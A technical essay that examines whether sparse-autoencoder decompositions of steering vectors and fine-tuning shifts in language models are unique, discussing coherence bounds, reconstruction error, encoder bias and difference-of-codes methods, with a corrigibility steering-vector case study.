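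Other measurements support the same conclusion without this ambiguity. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) computed the cosine between each decoder vector, or atom, and its nearest neighbour for SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. In some of the SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. For those SAEs, coherence guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single atom.

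Near-duplicates like these can make an explanation misleading. If a and b have a cosine of 0.97, then 4.1a − 4.1b is a vector of length one that is nearly perpendicular to both. An auditor who found those coefficients would report a large rise in one concept and an equally large fall in a nearly identical one. But the vector contains only the small difference between the two atoms, which may not correspond to either label.

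Most pairs are much further apart. The same paper found that nearest-neighbour cosines in Gemma Scope were well above those of random vectors, but that only a small fraction were extremely high. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the cosines between atoms of standard SAEs on vision models peak sharply at zero. μ can still be high in that case, because a few dozen nearly parallel pairs wouldn't visibly change a histogram of millions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space would also produce such a peak.

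Atoms with related meanings overlap more than the typical pair. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) took the best feature for each of 23 prefixes starting with "a" in two SAEs trained on Google's Gemini, which gave 22 distinct atoms in each. In the SAE with 32,768 atoms, the median cosine between them was 0.14. Since μ can't be smaller than that median, coherence can guarantee a unique decomposition for at most three atoms there, while the SAE uses 64 at a time. In the SAE with 131,072 atoms, the median was only 0.008, so the larger dictionary had less overlap in this group, though a low median sets no upper limit on μ.

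### Changing the coordinates

Section 1's argument that activation coordinates are arbitrary applies to cosines too. If we multiply every atom and the direction v by the same invertible matrix M, then MDz = Mv exactly when Dz = v, so the codes stay the same, apart from rescaling if we rescale the new atoms to length one. The same sets of atoms remain linearly dependent, so the spark doesn't change, but the angles between atoms can change.

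In the three-atom example, stretching the plane by a factor of √3 along the line through (1, −1) puts formality and politeness 120 degrees apart, with customer-service tone halfway between them. The coherence drops from 0.71 to 0.5, but (2, 1) maps to a vector with the same three explanations.

The coherence of a dictionary therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which doesn't affect which codes exist. Low coherence in any one coordinate system proves uniqueness in all of them, so an auditor could look for the M that minimizes μ. The Welch bound holds in every coordinate system, however, so the limits of 15 and 26 atoms would remain. Stretching the space also changes the size of any residual, so a dictionary with low coherence after stretching may be no more robust to error.

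Hu and colleagues use this freedom to replace the usual dot product of x and y with xᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y. This amounts to choosing M so that the transformed atoms spread evenly over all d dimensions. They then train their own SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and report that the atoms are almost perpendicular and that almost all codes meet the condition for uniqueness.

The second claim relies on a score that is weaker than the theorem. The score is the largest fraction q for which μ < 1/(2k − 1) still holds after replacing μ with the qth quantile of the cosines and k with the qth quantile of the number of active atoms. For Gemma 2 2B it averages 99.74 percent across layers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that at least this proportion of samples has a unique code. The score doesn't support that conclusion, because the theorem requires *every* pair of atoms to be below the threshold. Their SAEs for this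 model have about 37,000 atoms, which form 680 million pairs, so the remaining 0.26 percent is about 1.8 million pairs. Rival codes are most likely to involve these pairs. Even on this weaker score, the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs they tested averaged only 68.2 percent.

The evidence that the atoms are nearly perpendicular is also weaker than it looks. If the transformed atoms all have the same length, Hu and colleagues' choice of M makes the root-mean-square cosine equal to the Welch minimum for any dictionary that spans the space, even a random one. That minimum is 0.02 for their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The cosines would then cluster tightly around zero because of the choice of coordinates, so we can learn little about the model from their histogram.

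The training data may have made the task easy as well. Hu and colleagues trained these SAEs on activations from about 20,000 names of people, places and things, one activation per name. With 37,000 atoms, an SAE could reconstruct that set perfectly by giving each name its own atom. The trained SAEs instead use eight or nine atoms per activation, but high reconstruction accuracy and short codes are still unsurprising when there are more atoms than activations. A comparison run on Wikipedia text gave similar results at the same scale.

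Other papers assume low coherence instead of measuring it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealised sparse decoder can represent a curved set of activations, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, with one fixed group of k atoms. The proof requires μ < 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of the space that contains the curve. This k may be as low as 2, so the condition is much milder than for a whole activation. Even at k = 2, however, every cosine in the dictionary must be below 1/3, and the Gemma Scope SAEs with near-duplicate atoms don't meet that condition. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes k < c/μ in a theorem about recovering the true directions behind a model's reasoning. The assumption can't be checked, because the theorem gives no value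 for the constant c and concerns a true dictionary that nobody has.

### Codes without negative coefficients

SAE coefficients must be nonnegative, which rules out some codes. Of the three codes for (2, 1), this excludes the one that subtracts politeness and leaves the other two.

Requiring nonnegative coefficients can sometimes make a code unique, even without requiring sparsity. Suppose there is a vector w that is perpendicular to every atom in the support of v and has a positive dot product with every other atom. Then w · v = 0. In a nonnegative code for v, any atom outside the support would add a positive amount to w · v, and no other term could cancel it. So every nonnegative code for v uses only atoms in the support, and if those atoms are linearly independent, there is only one such code.

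The direction (1, 0) is an example. With w = (0, 1), formality has a dot product of zero and the other two atoms have positive ones. Formality alone is therefore the only nonnegative code for (1, 0), even when other codes may use any number of atoms. Customer-service tone does not have a unique code, because it lies between the other two atoms and an equal mixture of them reproduces it. The nonnegative combinations of all atoms form a cone, and the argument works for supports that lie on a face of that cone.

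This result doesn't apply to steering vectors and fine-tuning shifts, because they are differences and their codes need both positive and negative coefficients. Adding the negative of every atom to the dictionary would restore nonnegativity, but the result still wouldn't apply, because w would need a positive dot product with both dⱼ and −dⱼ for each atom dⱼ outside the support, which is impossible.

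Taking a difference can therefore destroy uniqueness. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on the other. Each has exactly one nonnegative code, namely formality for the first and politeness for the second. Their difference, (1, −1), has three codes with two atoms:

e₁ − e₂ = √2f − 2e₂ = 2e₁ − √2f

The first decomposition is a shift from politeness to formality. In the second, customer-service tone rises and politeness falls by twice as much as in the first. The third doesn't include politeness.

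### Why exact uniqueness is common

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still have unique codes, and almost every dictionary does. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the largest possible spark is d + 1. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. A smaller spark would require some set of d atoms to be dependent, which means their determinant would have to be exactly zero, and this has probability 0 when the entries are random in this way.

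With a random dictionary in 768 dimensions, a direction that has a code of 384 atoms or fewer has no other code that short. If the dictionary has 4,096 atoms, its coherence is typically about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes of up to three atoms. SAE training starts from random numbers and nothing in it favors exact linear dependencies, so the spark of a trained dictionary is probably also at or near the maximum, unless some atoms are exact copies. Confirming this would take too much computation, but if the spark is at its maximum of 769, a direction with an exact 40-atom code has no other exact code with fewer than 729 atoms.

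For most directions, uniqueness holds with even more atoms. If the spark is d + 1 and k is less than d, two different sets of k atoms span different k-dimensional subspaces, which intersect in a subspace of lower dimension. A combination of any k atoms with random coefficients will therefore almost surely lie outside every other such subspace. Uniqueness fails in the three-atom example because the space has only two dimensions, so any two atoms span all of it.

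This kind of uniqueness is fragile because two atoms with a cosine of 0.9999 count as fully distinct, although no measurement would distinguish them. A more useful guarantee would tolerate some error without being as pessimistic as coherence bounds, for example by covering most supports instead of all of them.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a result of this type. It concerns the simplest way to read a code, which is to take the dot product of v with each atom and keep the atoms that score above a threshold. For this to work on every possible support at once, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k². Vompa shows that if the atoms are random, and one asks only for a high probability of success on any given support, a number of dimensions proportional to k log K is enough. In the absence of noise, the condition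 is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2K/p)

where ε is the largest tolerable interference and p is the probability of failure. If all active coefficients equal 1, a threshold of one half separates active from inactive atoms as long as the interference stays below 0.5. Allowing a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula then guarantees success for 7 atoms when d is 768 and K is 4,096, and for 19 atoms when d is 2,304 and K is 16,384. That is better than the three atoms that coherence certifies for a random dictionary of the smaller size, but it still falls far short of the 40 or 173 in use. The formula is conservative, and methods that do more than take one dot product per atom can recover longer codes.

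A bigger problem is the assumption that atoms point in random directions regardless of which ones are active together. Vompa observes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. The support of a steering vector is likely to contain many such atoms, since the vector comes from prompts about a single behaviour. The Gemini prefix atoms have a median cosine of 0.14, which suggests how much such a group can overlap. An average over all supports may therefore be a poor guide to the supports an auditor encounters.

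All of these results also assume that a few atoms can reproduce v exactly, which is almost never true of a measured direction. The vectors that 40 atoms can reproduce exactly lie in a finite number of 40-dimensional subspaces, which together have zero volume in 768-dimensional space. Even slight sampling noise moves v off all of them. If the dictionary has the maximum spark, reproducing the noisy v exactly takes 768 atoms, and any 768 atoms in the dictionary can do it.

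## How reconstruction error weakens uniqueness

A few atoms almost never reproduce a measured direction exactly, so an auditor has to accept a code that leaves some residual, and other codes may then be just as acceptable. Suppose z and z′ each use at most k atoms and reconstruct v with a residual no longer than ε. How far apart can the two codes be?

### A bound on the distance between codes

Dz and Dz′ both lie within ε of v, so they lie within 2ε of each other. The difference h = z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so the restricted isometry property gives (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ 4ε². Taking square roots,

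‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

Setting ε to zero gives exact uniqueness again. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, proved a version that uses coherence. It follows from the estimate δ₂ₖ ≤ (2k − 1)μ:

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − (2k − 1)μ), for k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, extend the result to every k below half the spark. They replace the square root with σ, the smallest length Dx can have when x is a code of length one that uses at most 2k atoms. For these k, σ is positive and the codes differ by at most 2ε/σ. This covers codes with many more atoms than the coherence condition allows.

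They conclude that all unique sparse decompositions are stable, but only in the sense that the difference between codes grows at most in proportion to ε. The constant 1/σ can be very large. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9999, σ is at most 0.01, so the bound is at least 200ε. If v also has length one and the residual has length 0.01, the bound allows the codes to differ by 2, which is more than the length of a typical code for v.

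Such differences occur in practice. If v lies halfway between two atoms with a cosine of 0.97, like the near-duplicates in Gemma Scope, either atom alone reconstructs v with an error of 1.5 percent of its squared length, and the two resulting codes have no atom in common.

The bound is also weak for dictionaries without near-duplicates. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and the lowest coherence that the Welch bound permits, two codes of ten atoms each could differ by up to about 3.2ε. A residual with 12 percent of v's squared length has 35 percent of v's length, so the bound allows the codes to differ by up to 1.1 times the length of v. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem for SAEs whose decoder columns are mostly zeros, but it presents the theorem as motivation for the design and does not claim that it covers the trained models.

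### Stable coefficients with an unstable support

Two codes can have similar coefficients and still use different atoms. If v is one part formality plus 0.05 parts politeness, dropping politeness changes the code by only 0.05. But an auditor who lists the concepts in the support would report two changes from the first code and one from the second. Donoho and colleagues note that their stability bounds do not determine which atoms belong in the support.

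The bound fixes the support if it is smaller than the smallest nonzero coefficient, because removing an atom changes the code by at least that atom's coefficient. If v has length one and k equal coefficients on perpendicular atoms, each coefficient is about 1/√k. The bound is 2ε, so the residual's squared length must be less than 1/(4k) of v's. This limit is 2.5 percent for ten atoms and 0.6 percent for 40, and it is lower if the atoms overlap.

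A residual can exceed this limit and still leave the support determined, depending on where it points. Gribonval, Figueras i Ventura and Vandergheynst (2005), in *A Simple Test to Check the Optimality of Sparse Signal Approximations*, give a test that takes this into account and works on a code from any solver. Take the dot product of the residual e with every atom. Write |e|₁ for the largest in absolute value, and |e|₂ₖ for the square root of the sum of the 2k largest squares. If

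|e|₁ + |e|₂ₖ < (σ²/2) × (smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value)

then every other code that is at least as sparse and at least as accurate has the same support.

For example, suppose ten equal coefficients on perpendicular atoms account for 88 percent of v in 768 dimensions. If the other 12 percent is spread evenly over the remaining dimensions, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.15, so the code passes. If the same residual lies along only four other atoms, the left side is 0.52 and the code fails. The dot products take little compute, but σ is as hard to compute as the RIP constant. Gribonval and colleagues suggest a computable substitute, but it adds up cosines between atoms, so near-duplicate atoms make it almost useless.

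### The cost of replacing an atom

It is easier to see how much ambiguity a residual allows by replacing one atom and measuring how much worse the fit becomes. Let v be the sum of k nearly perpendicular atoms, each with coefficient α, so that ‖v‖² ≈ kα². Replace d₁ with another atom b that has cosine c with d₁ and is nearly perpendicular to the rest. The best coefficient for b is cα, and the new error is α(d₁ − cb), which has squared length α²(1 − c²). As a share of ‖v‖², the replacement costs

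(1 − c²)/k

This is about 3.3 percent when k = 10 and c = 0.82, the size of the cosine that Mayne and colleagues found between two features.

| Cosine with the original atom | Cost in a 10-atom code | Cost in a 40-atom code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as dropping the atom) | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.82 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.97 | 0.6% | 0.15% |

A negative cosine of the same size adds the same error, because codes for differences can use negative coefficients. If the coefficients are unequal, replacing an atom that has a small coefficient adds less error. Overlap between b and the other atoms can also reduce the error, since refitting all the coefficients may remove some of it. The calculation assumes that the original code was exact.

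Real codes leave much more than 3.3 percent unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active atoms on ten language models. They set aside the direction along which activations vary most, because a few extremely large values dominate it. Outside that direction, the SAEs failed to explain 12 to 33 percent of the variance. This error is hard to see in the usual score, which includes the dominant direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of all variance but left 33 percent unexplained outside that direction.

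Those figures describe activations, and the residual of a steering vector may be larger or smaller. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used SAE atoms to approximate 50 steering vectors in LLaVA-Next, a vision-language model. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for two classes of image. They report that fewer than 100 atoms approximate these vectors well, as measured by cosine similarity. A high cosine can still leave a substantial residual, because the unexplained share is one minus the square of the cosine. A cosine of 0.95 leaves 9.8 percent, about three times the error from the replacement above. To get the residual below 3.3 percent, the cosine must exceed 0.983.

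Two codes with large residuals can still differ in quality, so an auditor could prefer one that leaves 15 percent unexplained to one that leaves 18 percent. But that preference rests on a difference of 3 percentage points, when both codes leave at least 15 percent unexplained.

### Choosing the number of atoms

In the three-atom dictionary, the choice of k involves a tradeoff between reconstruction error and uniqueness. For v = (2, 1) and k = 1, the single best code is customer-service tone, which leaves a residual of 10 percent of the squared length. Formality alone leaves 20 percent, so an auditor who tolerates a residual that large must accept both codes. With k = 2, the residual disappears, but three codes fit exactly.

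Replacing an atom also adds less error when the code has more atoms. Rajaram and colleagues found that 20 atoms steered about as well as the original vector. Going from 20 equal coefficients to 100 would reduce the error added by one replacement at c = 0.82 from 1.6 to 0.3 percent. Their SAE used only about five atoms on a typical activation, which fits the earlier point that a difference can need many more atoms than the activations it came from.

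A larger k does not reduce the *share* of atoms that one could replace at a fixed tolerance. Replacing m atoms adds about m(1 − c²)/k to the residual, if the replacements barely overlap. If a k-atom code is exact but the auditor accepts any residual up to a share ρ, one could replace a fraction ρ/(1 − c²) of the atoms. At c = 0.82 and ρ = 12 percent, that is 37 percent of the atoms. At ρ = 33 percent it is all of them, if each has a neighbour at c = 0.82. In practice coefficients are unequal, and the atoms that a larger k adds usually have the smallest ones. An auditor can therefore be more confident about the largest terms in a code than about the smallest.

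The k used to train the dictionary is a separate choice, and reconstruction error is a poor guide to it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. When k was lower than the true number of active features, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than an SAE built from the correct features, because its atoms mixed several features. In a similar test with curved features, Bhalla and colleagues found that compact groups of atoms represented the features best at an intermediate k. Smaller values split each curve among unrelated atoms, and larger values activated many redundant atoms.

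Even with k set correctly, a small residual doesn't show that the atoms are right. In another artificial test, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs reconstructed the data well but found almost none of the true features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent in the same setting but only 43 percent in a harder one, where it still did best.

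### Structure in the residual

The bounds above hold for any residual of length at most ε, random or not. The more optimistic evidence depends on the residual being random. When Donoho and colleagues tested their theory on artificial signals, typical errors were far below the bounds, and one method recovered the support almost perfectly. But they placed one to three active atoms at random and added Gaussian noise. Random noise in a high-dimensional space is spread almost evenly across all directions, so it has little overlap with any particular atom.

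SAE residuals are much more regular. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residual from the activation with a linear map for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. The residual's squared length was usually even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Searching for better codes with the same dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent, which suggests that most of the error comes from the dictionary.

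Suppose an auditor encodes the activations for each pair of prompts, subtracts one code from the other and averages the results. Errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt average out as the sample grows. But if part of the error is a linear function Ba of the activation a, that part averages to Bv, where v is the average difference in activations, and adding more prompts doesn't remove it.

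A structured residual can also reverse the choice between two atoms. In the ten-atom example, suppose the code leaves a 12 percent residual and b has a cosine of 0.82 with the atom it would replace. If b also has a cosine of 0.15 with the residual, the replacement fits exactly as well as the original, and with a higher cosine it fits better. A random residual in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with b, but 0.15 is much more plausible if the dictionary lacks a feature that resembles b.

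In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out which features an optimal dictionary trained with a penalty on coefficients can leave out. A missing feature can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each atom is inactive, but not if it occurs only when a particular atom is active. For example, if the dictionary has an atom for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog atom includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Missing features can therefore change the atoms in ways that a small residual would not reveal.

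Some of the residual may be features that a more specialised dictionary would contain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller residuals on such text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did, and that less of the residual was linearly predictable.

It is less clear whether these errors also have an unusual effect on the model. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work, the gap disappeared when the errors were compared with differences between two real activations instead. The errors may therefore do more damage than random changes only because they point in directions the model uses.

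### Groups of similar atoms

An auditor may know what two similar atoms contribute together without being able to tell which of them belongs in a code. If atoms a and b have a cosine of 0.97, changing both coefficients by the same amount moves the reconstruction much further than raising one and lowering the other by that amount. If two codes for v differ only on this pair, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε. That limits the part of the change that is equal in both coefficients to 1.4ε, but allows up to 11.5ε for the part that is opposite. The data therefore determine the sum of the two coefficients about eight times more precisely than the difference.

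The same holds for larger groups. Write the difference between two codes as h_G on the atoms in a group G and h_R on all the others. If every atom in G is perpendicular to every atom outside it, then

‖D_G h_G‖² + ‖D_R h_R‖² = ‖Dh‖² ≤ 4ε²

So the group's total contribution to v can change by at most 2ε, however similar its members are. If the group's span is not orthogonal to the span of the other atoms, the limit rises to 2ε/√(1 − γ²), where γ is the largest cosine between a vector in one span and a vector in the other. An auditor could then report that v contains a certain amount of "politeness or customer-service tone" without choosing between the two. Such groups are common where a large dictionary splits one broad concept among several atoms.

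Delisle and Tan give an extreme case. The dominant direction in their activations is well defined, but TopK training can reconstruct it from one atom that points along it or from several that partly do, as long as their other components cancel. Different training runs produced different sets of atoms. Removing one atom from a set could make the model's predictions much worse, mostly because the remaining atoms' unwanted components no longer cancelled, so the damage was weak evidence of what the removed atom meant.

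Adding a penalty on coefficient size made the choice of atoms much more repeatable. In GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important atoms that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction stayed at 13.9 percent. Reconstruction error alone therefore could not have distinguished one set of atoms from another.

A group needs to be small to be informative. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that atoms that rarely reappear across runs still span similar subspaces. But the effective dimension of these subspaces is more than 450, about 60 percent of the whole space, so an auditor learns little from knowing that part of v lies in one of them.

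Similar atoms can be distinct, reproducible features of the dictionary even when the residual of a particular v is too large to show which of them v contains. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expected atoms in crowded regions to reappear less often across training runs, but found that they reappear more often. Matching atoms from different runs also activated on largely the same tokens.

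## What happens when a direction is fed to an autoencoder's encoder

All the codes compared so far fit v to within some error. The quickest way to get a code is to run v through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation, but the result may not fit v at all. Mayne and colleagues worked out why in a case study of corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or modify it. They built a steering vector from 290 pairs of multiple-choice prompts and tested it on the other 50 pairs in the dataset. One question asks the model whether it consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay. They took the vector from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where it steered best, and encoded it with the 16,384-atom Gemma Scope SAE described earlier.

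### The encoder's bias

As a control, Mayne and colleagues also encoded a zero vector, which contains no concepts and should therefore have no active atoms. Its code was almost the same as the steering vector's. These are the steering vector's five largest coefficients:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five (at most 10.74) |
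| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector makes every dot product in the encoder zero, so its coefficients depend only on the encoder's bias. A steering vector is much shorter than an activation, so its dot products are small and the bias still dominates. Features 4888 and 15603 were also the top features for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

Mayne and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the code reflects only the bias. Subtracting the zero vector's coefficients shows that v itself adds 6.0 to feature 4888, 0.4 to feature 15603 and at least 11.9 to feature 12695. So the code contains some information about v, but its ranking is misleading, because v contributes most to the feature ranked third among these five.

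Rescaling v to the length of a typical activation doesn't help, because v lacks a large component that activations share whatever the text. On random text, this component gives feature 4888 a dot product of about −86, and the SAE has learned a bias of +86.20 that cancels it and keeps the feature near zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component from v, but the encoder still adds the bias. The dot product for v is about +6, rather than the −86 needed to cancel the bias, so making v ten times longer would raise the coefficient from 95 to about 149.

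SAEs that subtract a bias b from the input, instead of adding one to the scores, have the same problem. Their encoders map the zero vector to the scores −Wb. If the bias were left out when encoding v, the zero vector would get an empty code, but the encoder would still discard every negative score.

### Missing negative coefficients

Of the features that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 percent fired more strongly on the negative prompts, where the model's answer is not corrigible. Those features should have negative coefficients in v, but the encoder sets them to zero. A share near half is unsurprising, since swapping the two sets of prompts would reverse every sign. Most of these differences could also be tiny, so Mayne and colleagues looked at the 100 features with the largest average differences for each of seven behaviours. For each behaviour, between 44 and 58 of those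 differences were negative.

The encoder can also drop one feature's negative coefficient and give another feature a spurious positive one. Feature 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so v has a negative component along it. Feature 3517 rarely fires on either set, but its cosine with feature 14004 is −0.82. Suppose v were −10 times feature 14004's unit vector, and the encoder's rows were the features' unit vectors. Ignoring the bias, feature 14004 would score −10, which the encoder sets to zero, and feature 3517 would score +8.2. This SAE keeps a score only if it exceeds the feature's threshold. The thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86, so 8.2 could well exceed feature 3517's. If it did, an auditor would report an increase in a concept that hardly appeared in either set of prompts.

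Mayne and colleagues think it is more natural to say that v reduces feature 14004. They base this on how the features fire on the prompts, which is information that v alone does not contain. They also suggest that both readings could be right, depending on the activation. Adding v to an activation that contains feature 14004 would reduce that feature, while adding it to one that doesn't might activate feature 3517. In that case, no single interpretation of v would hold for every activation, though they did not test this.

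### Anger and weddings in GPT-2 XL

Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind had already encountered the problem of negative features in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. They studied two steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, using SAEs with 131,072 atoms, most of which never fired. They measured success by how often the steered text contained words from a target list, and damage by how much worse steering made the model at predicting ordinary text.

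The anger vector was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm". Conmy and Nanda encoded the activation on "Anger" alone and found that the strongest feature, with 16 percent of the total coefficient, clearly represented anger. Steering with that feature alone produced more angry words for the same damage than steering with the original vector. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour in the way its label describes. But because a small part of the vector steered better than the whole, steering performance is a poor measure of how well a code describes v.

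The wedding vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and the same sentence with "do not" added. Most of the active features were interpretable, but many concerned the wording, such as the word "about", plurals, and the spaces used to pad the prompts to equal length. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the interpretable features of the positive prompt, the result steered much worse than the original vector. Subtracting the three or five strongest features found only in the negative prompt improved steering drastically over a baseline built from the positive prompt's top ten features. The first three seemed to relate to the word "constantly", so a person choosing features by their labels would probably have left them out. Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them mattered so much.

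### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues propose a repair that avoids encoding v. Write f for the encoder. For each pair of prompts, encode the two activations separately, subtract one code from the other, and average over all pairs:

z = average of [f(a₊) − f(a₋)]

Here a₊ is the activation on the positive prompt and a₋ the activation on the negative one. Both contain the shared component that the bias is there to cancel, and the subtraction allows negative coefficients. If the SAE reconstructs a₊ with error e₊ and a₋ with error e₋, then

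v = Dz + average of (e₊ − e₋)

This holds exactly, so the residual is what remains of the two errors after averaging. Mayne and colleagues note that using the SAE twice may increase the effect of its errors.

The method also assumes that the SAE works equally well on both sets of activations. That is less certain for a fine-tuning shift, where one set comes from a model the SAE may not have been trained on. Even in the corrigibility study, the SAE came from a collection trained mostly on the base model, while the activations came from the instruction-tuned one.

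A less obvious consequence is that z depends on more than v. Take the three-atom dictionary from earlier and an encoder that always finds the sparsest nonnegative code. Each of these pairs of activations has the difference (1, −1):

- (1, 0) and (0, 1) give formality − politeness.
- (1, 1) and (0, 2) give 1.41 × customer-service tone − 2 × politeness.
- (2, 0) and (1, 1) give 2 × formality − 1.41 × customer-service tone.

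These are the three codes that fitted (1, −1) equally well when only the difference was known. The method uses the activations to choose among them, so it explains a change between two particular sets of activations. That suits an audit of a measured shift, but it does not directly apply to a steering vector found by gradient descent, which is not computed from two sets of activations. One could encode activations before and after adding such a vector, but the result would depend on the activations chosen.

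### Tests of the difference of codes

Subtracting codes has become a common way to choose atoms for steering. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes comparing average codes as one of the two main approaches, and *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) decodes the largest signed differences into a vector that steers a model towards a chosen language. Most of this work tests whether the resulting vector steers well. Mayne and colleagues had instead required the vector rebuilt from the codes to have the same properties as the original.

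Conmy and Nanda had tried something close to this on the wedding vector by passing both prompts through the SAE and subtracting one output from the other, without selecting any features. The rebuilt vector steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high strengths. So the SAE's errors on the two prompts did not cancel well enough to leave steering unchanged.

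Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, kept only the atoms with the largest absolute differences. They then added back the SAE's reconstruction error, so their vector equals v minus the contribution of the dropped atoms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the plain corrigibility vector raised the share of corrigible answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 18 points for the version with 1,000 atoms and 10 for the version with 2,000. The best of four settings beat the plain vector on five of six behaviours. But each test used 50 prompts, so a four-point difference is two answers, and taking the best of four settings favours the new method. A code with 1,000 atoms is also far too long for a person to read as an explanation.

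Methods agree better on the largest terms, though the evidence comes from a single direction. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* extracted a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini by comparing the model's weights with those of a version edited to stop refusing. Inference-time optimisation, which discards the encoder and searches for coefficients directly, reconstructed this direction from two atoms. The same two atoms had the largest values when the average codes of harmful and harmless prompts were subtracted. This agreement is more impressive because one method started from weights and the other from prompts, but it covers only two coefficients.

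Further down the list, many atoms seem unrelated to the behaviour. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, subtracted codes for 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour and kept the positive differences. A language model read the atoms' labels and judged more than 93.6 percent of them irrelevant. That share doesn't weight atoms by their coefficients, and a label can miss an atom's role, as the wedding experiment showed. The result still suggests that most atoms in an unfiltered difference of codes from so few prompts are unrelated to the behaviour.

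Negative coefficients are especially sensitive to the choice of prompts. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtracted average codes for nine steering targets on Gemma 2. For "conspiracy", the undesired examples included a sentence about rain in the forecast, and one of the most negative atoms represented descriptions of weather. Another represented evidence-based research, which is closer to the intended contrast. Soo and colleagues found that negative atoms often made steering worse, and eventually used only positive ones.

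This seems to contradict the wedding experiment, where negative atoms helped, but the prompts may explain the difference. Conmy and Nanda's two sentences differed only by "do not", while Soo and colleagues' undesired examples covered many unrelated subjects. The weather atom was more active in the undesired examples, so its coefficient correctly describes the two sets of prompts, but it would be a mistake to read it as part of the model's representation of conspiracy.

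### Encoders that allow negative coefficients

The SAE itself can also be changed to allow negative coefficients. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts from the problem of finding the best code for an activation given a fixed dictionary. One step of a standard algorithm, starting from an empty code, takes the activation's dot products with the atoms and then moves to the nearest permitted code. If a permitted code has at most k nonzero coefficients and no negative ones, this step gives the TopK rule. Allowing negative coefficients gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k dot products with the largest absolute values. For example, if the dot products are 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3.

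Under the older rules, an SAE needs two atoms to represent a contrast that runs both ways along one line. With AbsTopK, one atom can represent both directions, and Zhu and colleagues show one whose activation is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Training with AbsTopK could therefore remove the need for opposed pairs like features 14004 and 3517. Switching an existing dictionary to AbsTopK without retraining would not be enough, because the rule could keep both atoms of an opposed pair. For example, if v contained −10 times one atom and a second atom had a cosine of −0.82 with the first, their scores would be −10 and +8.2. Decoding both would give −16.7 along the first atom instead of −10.

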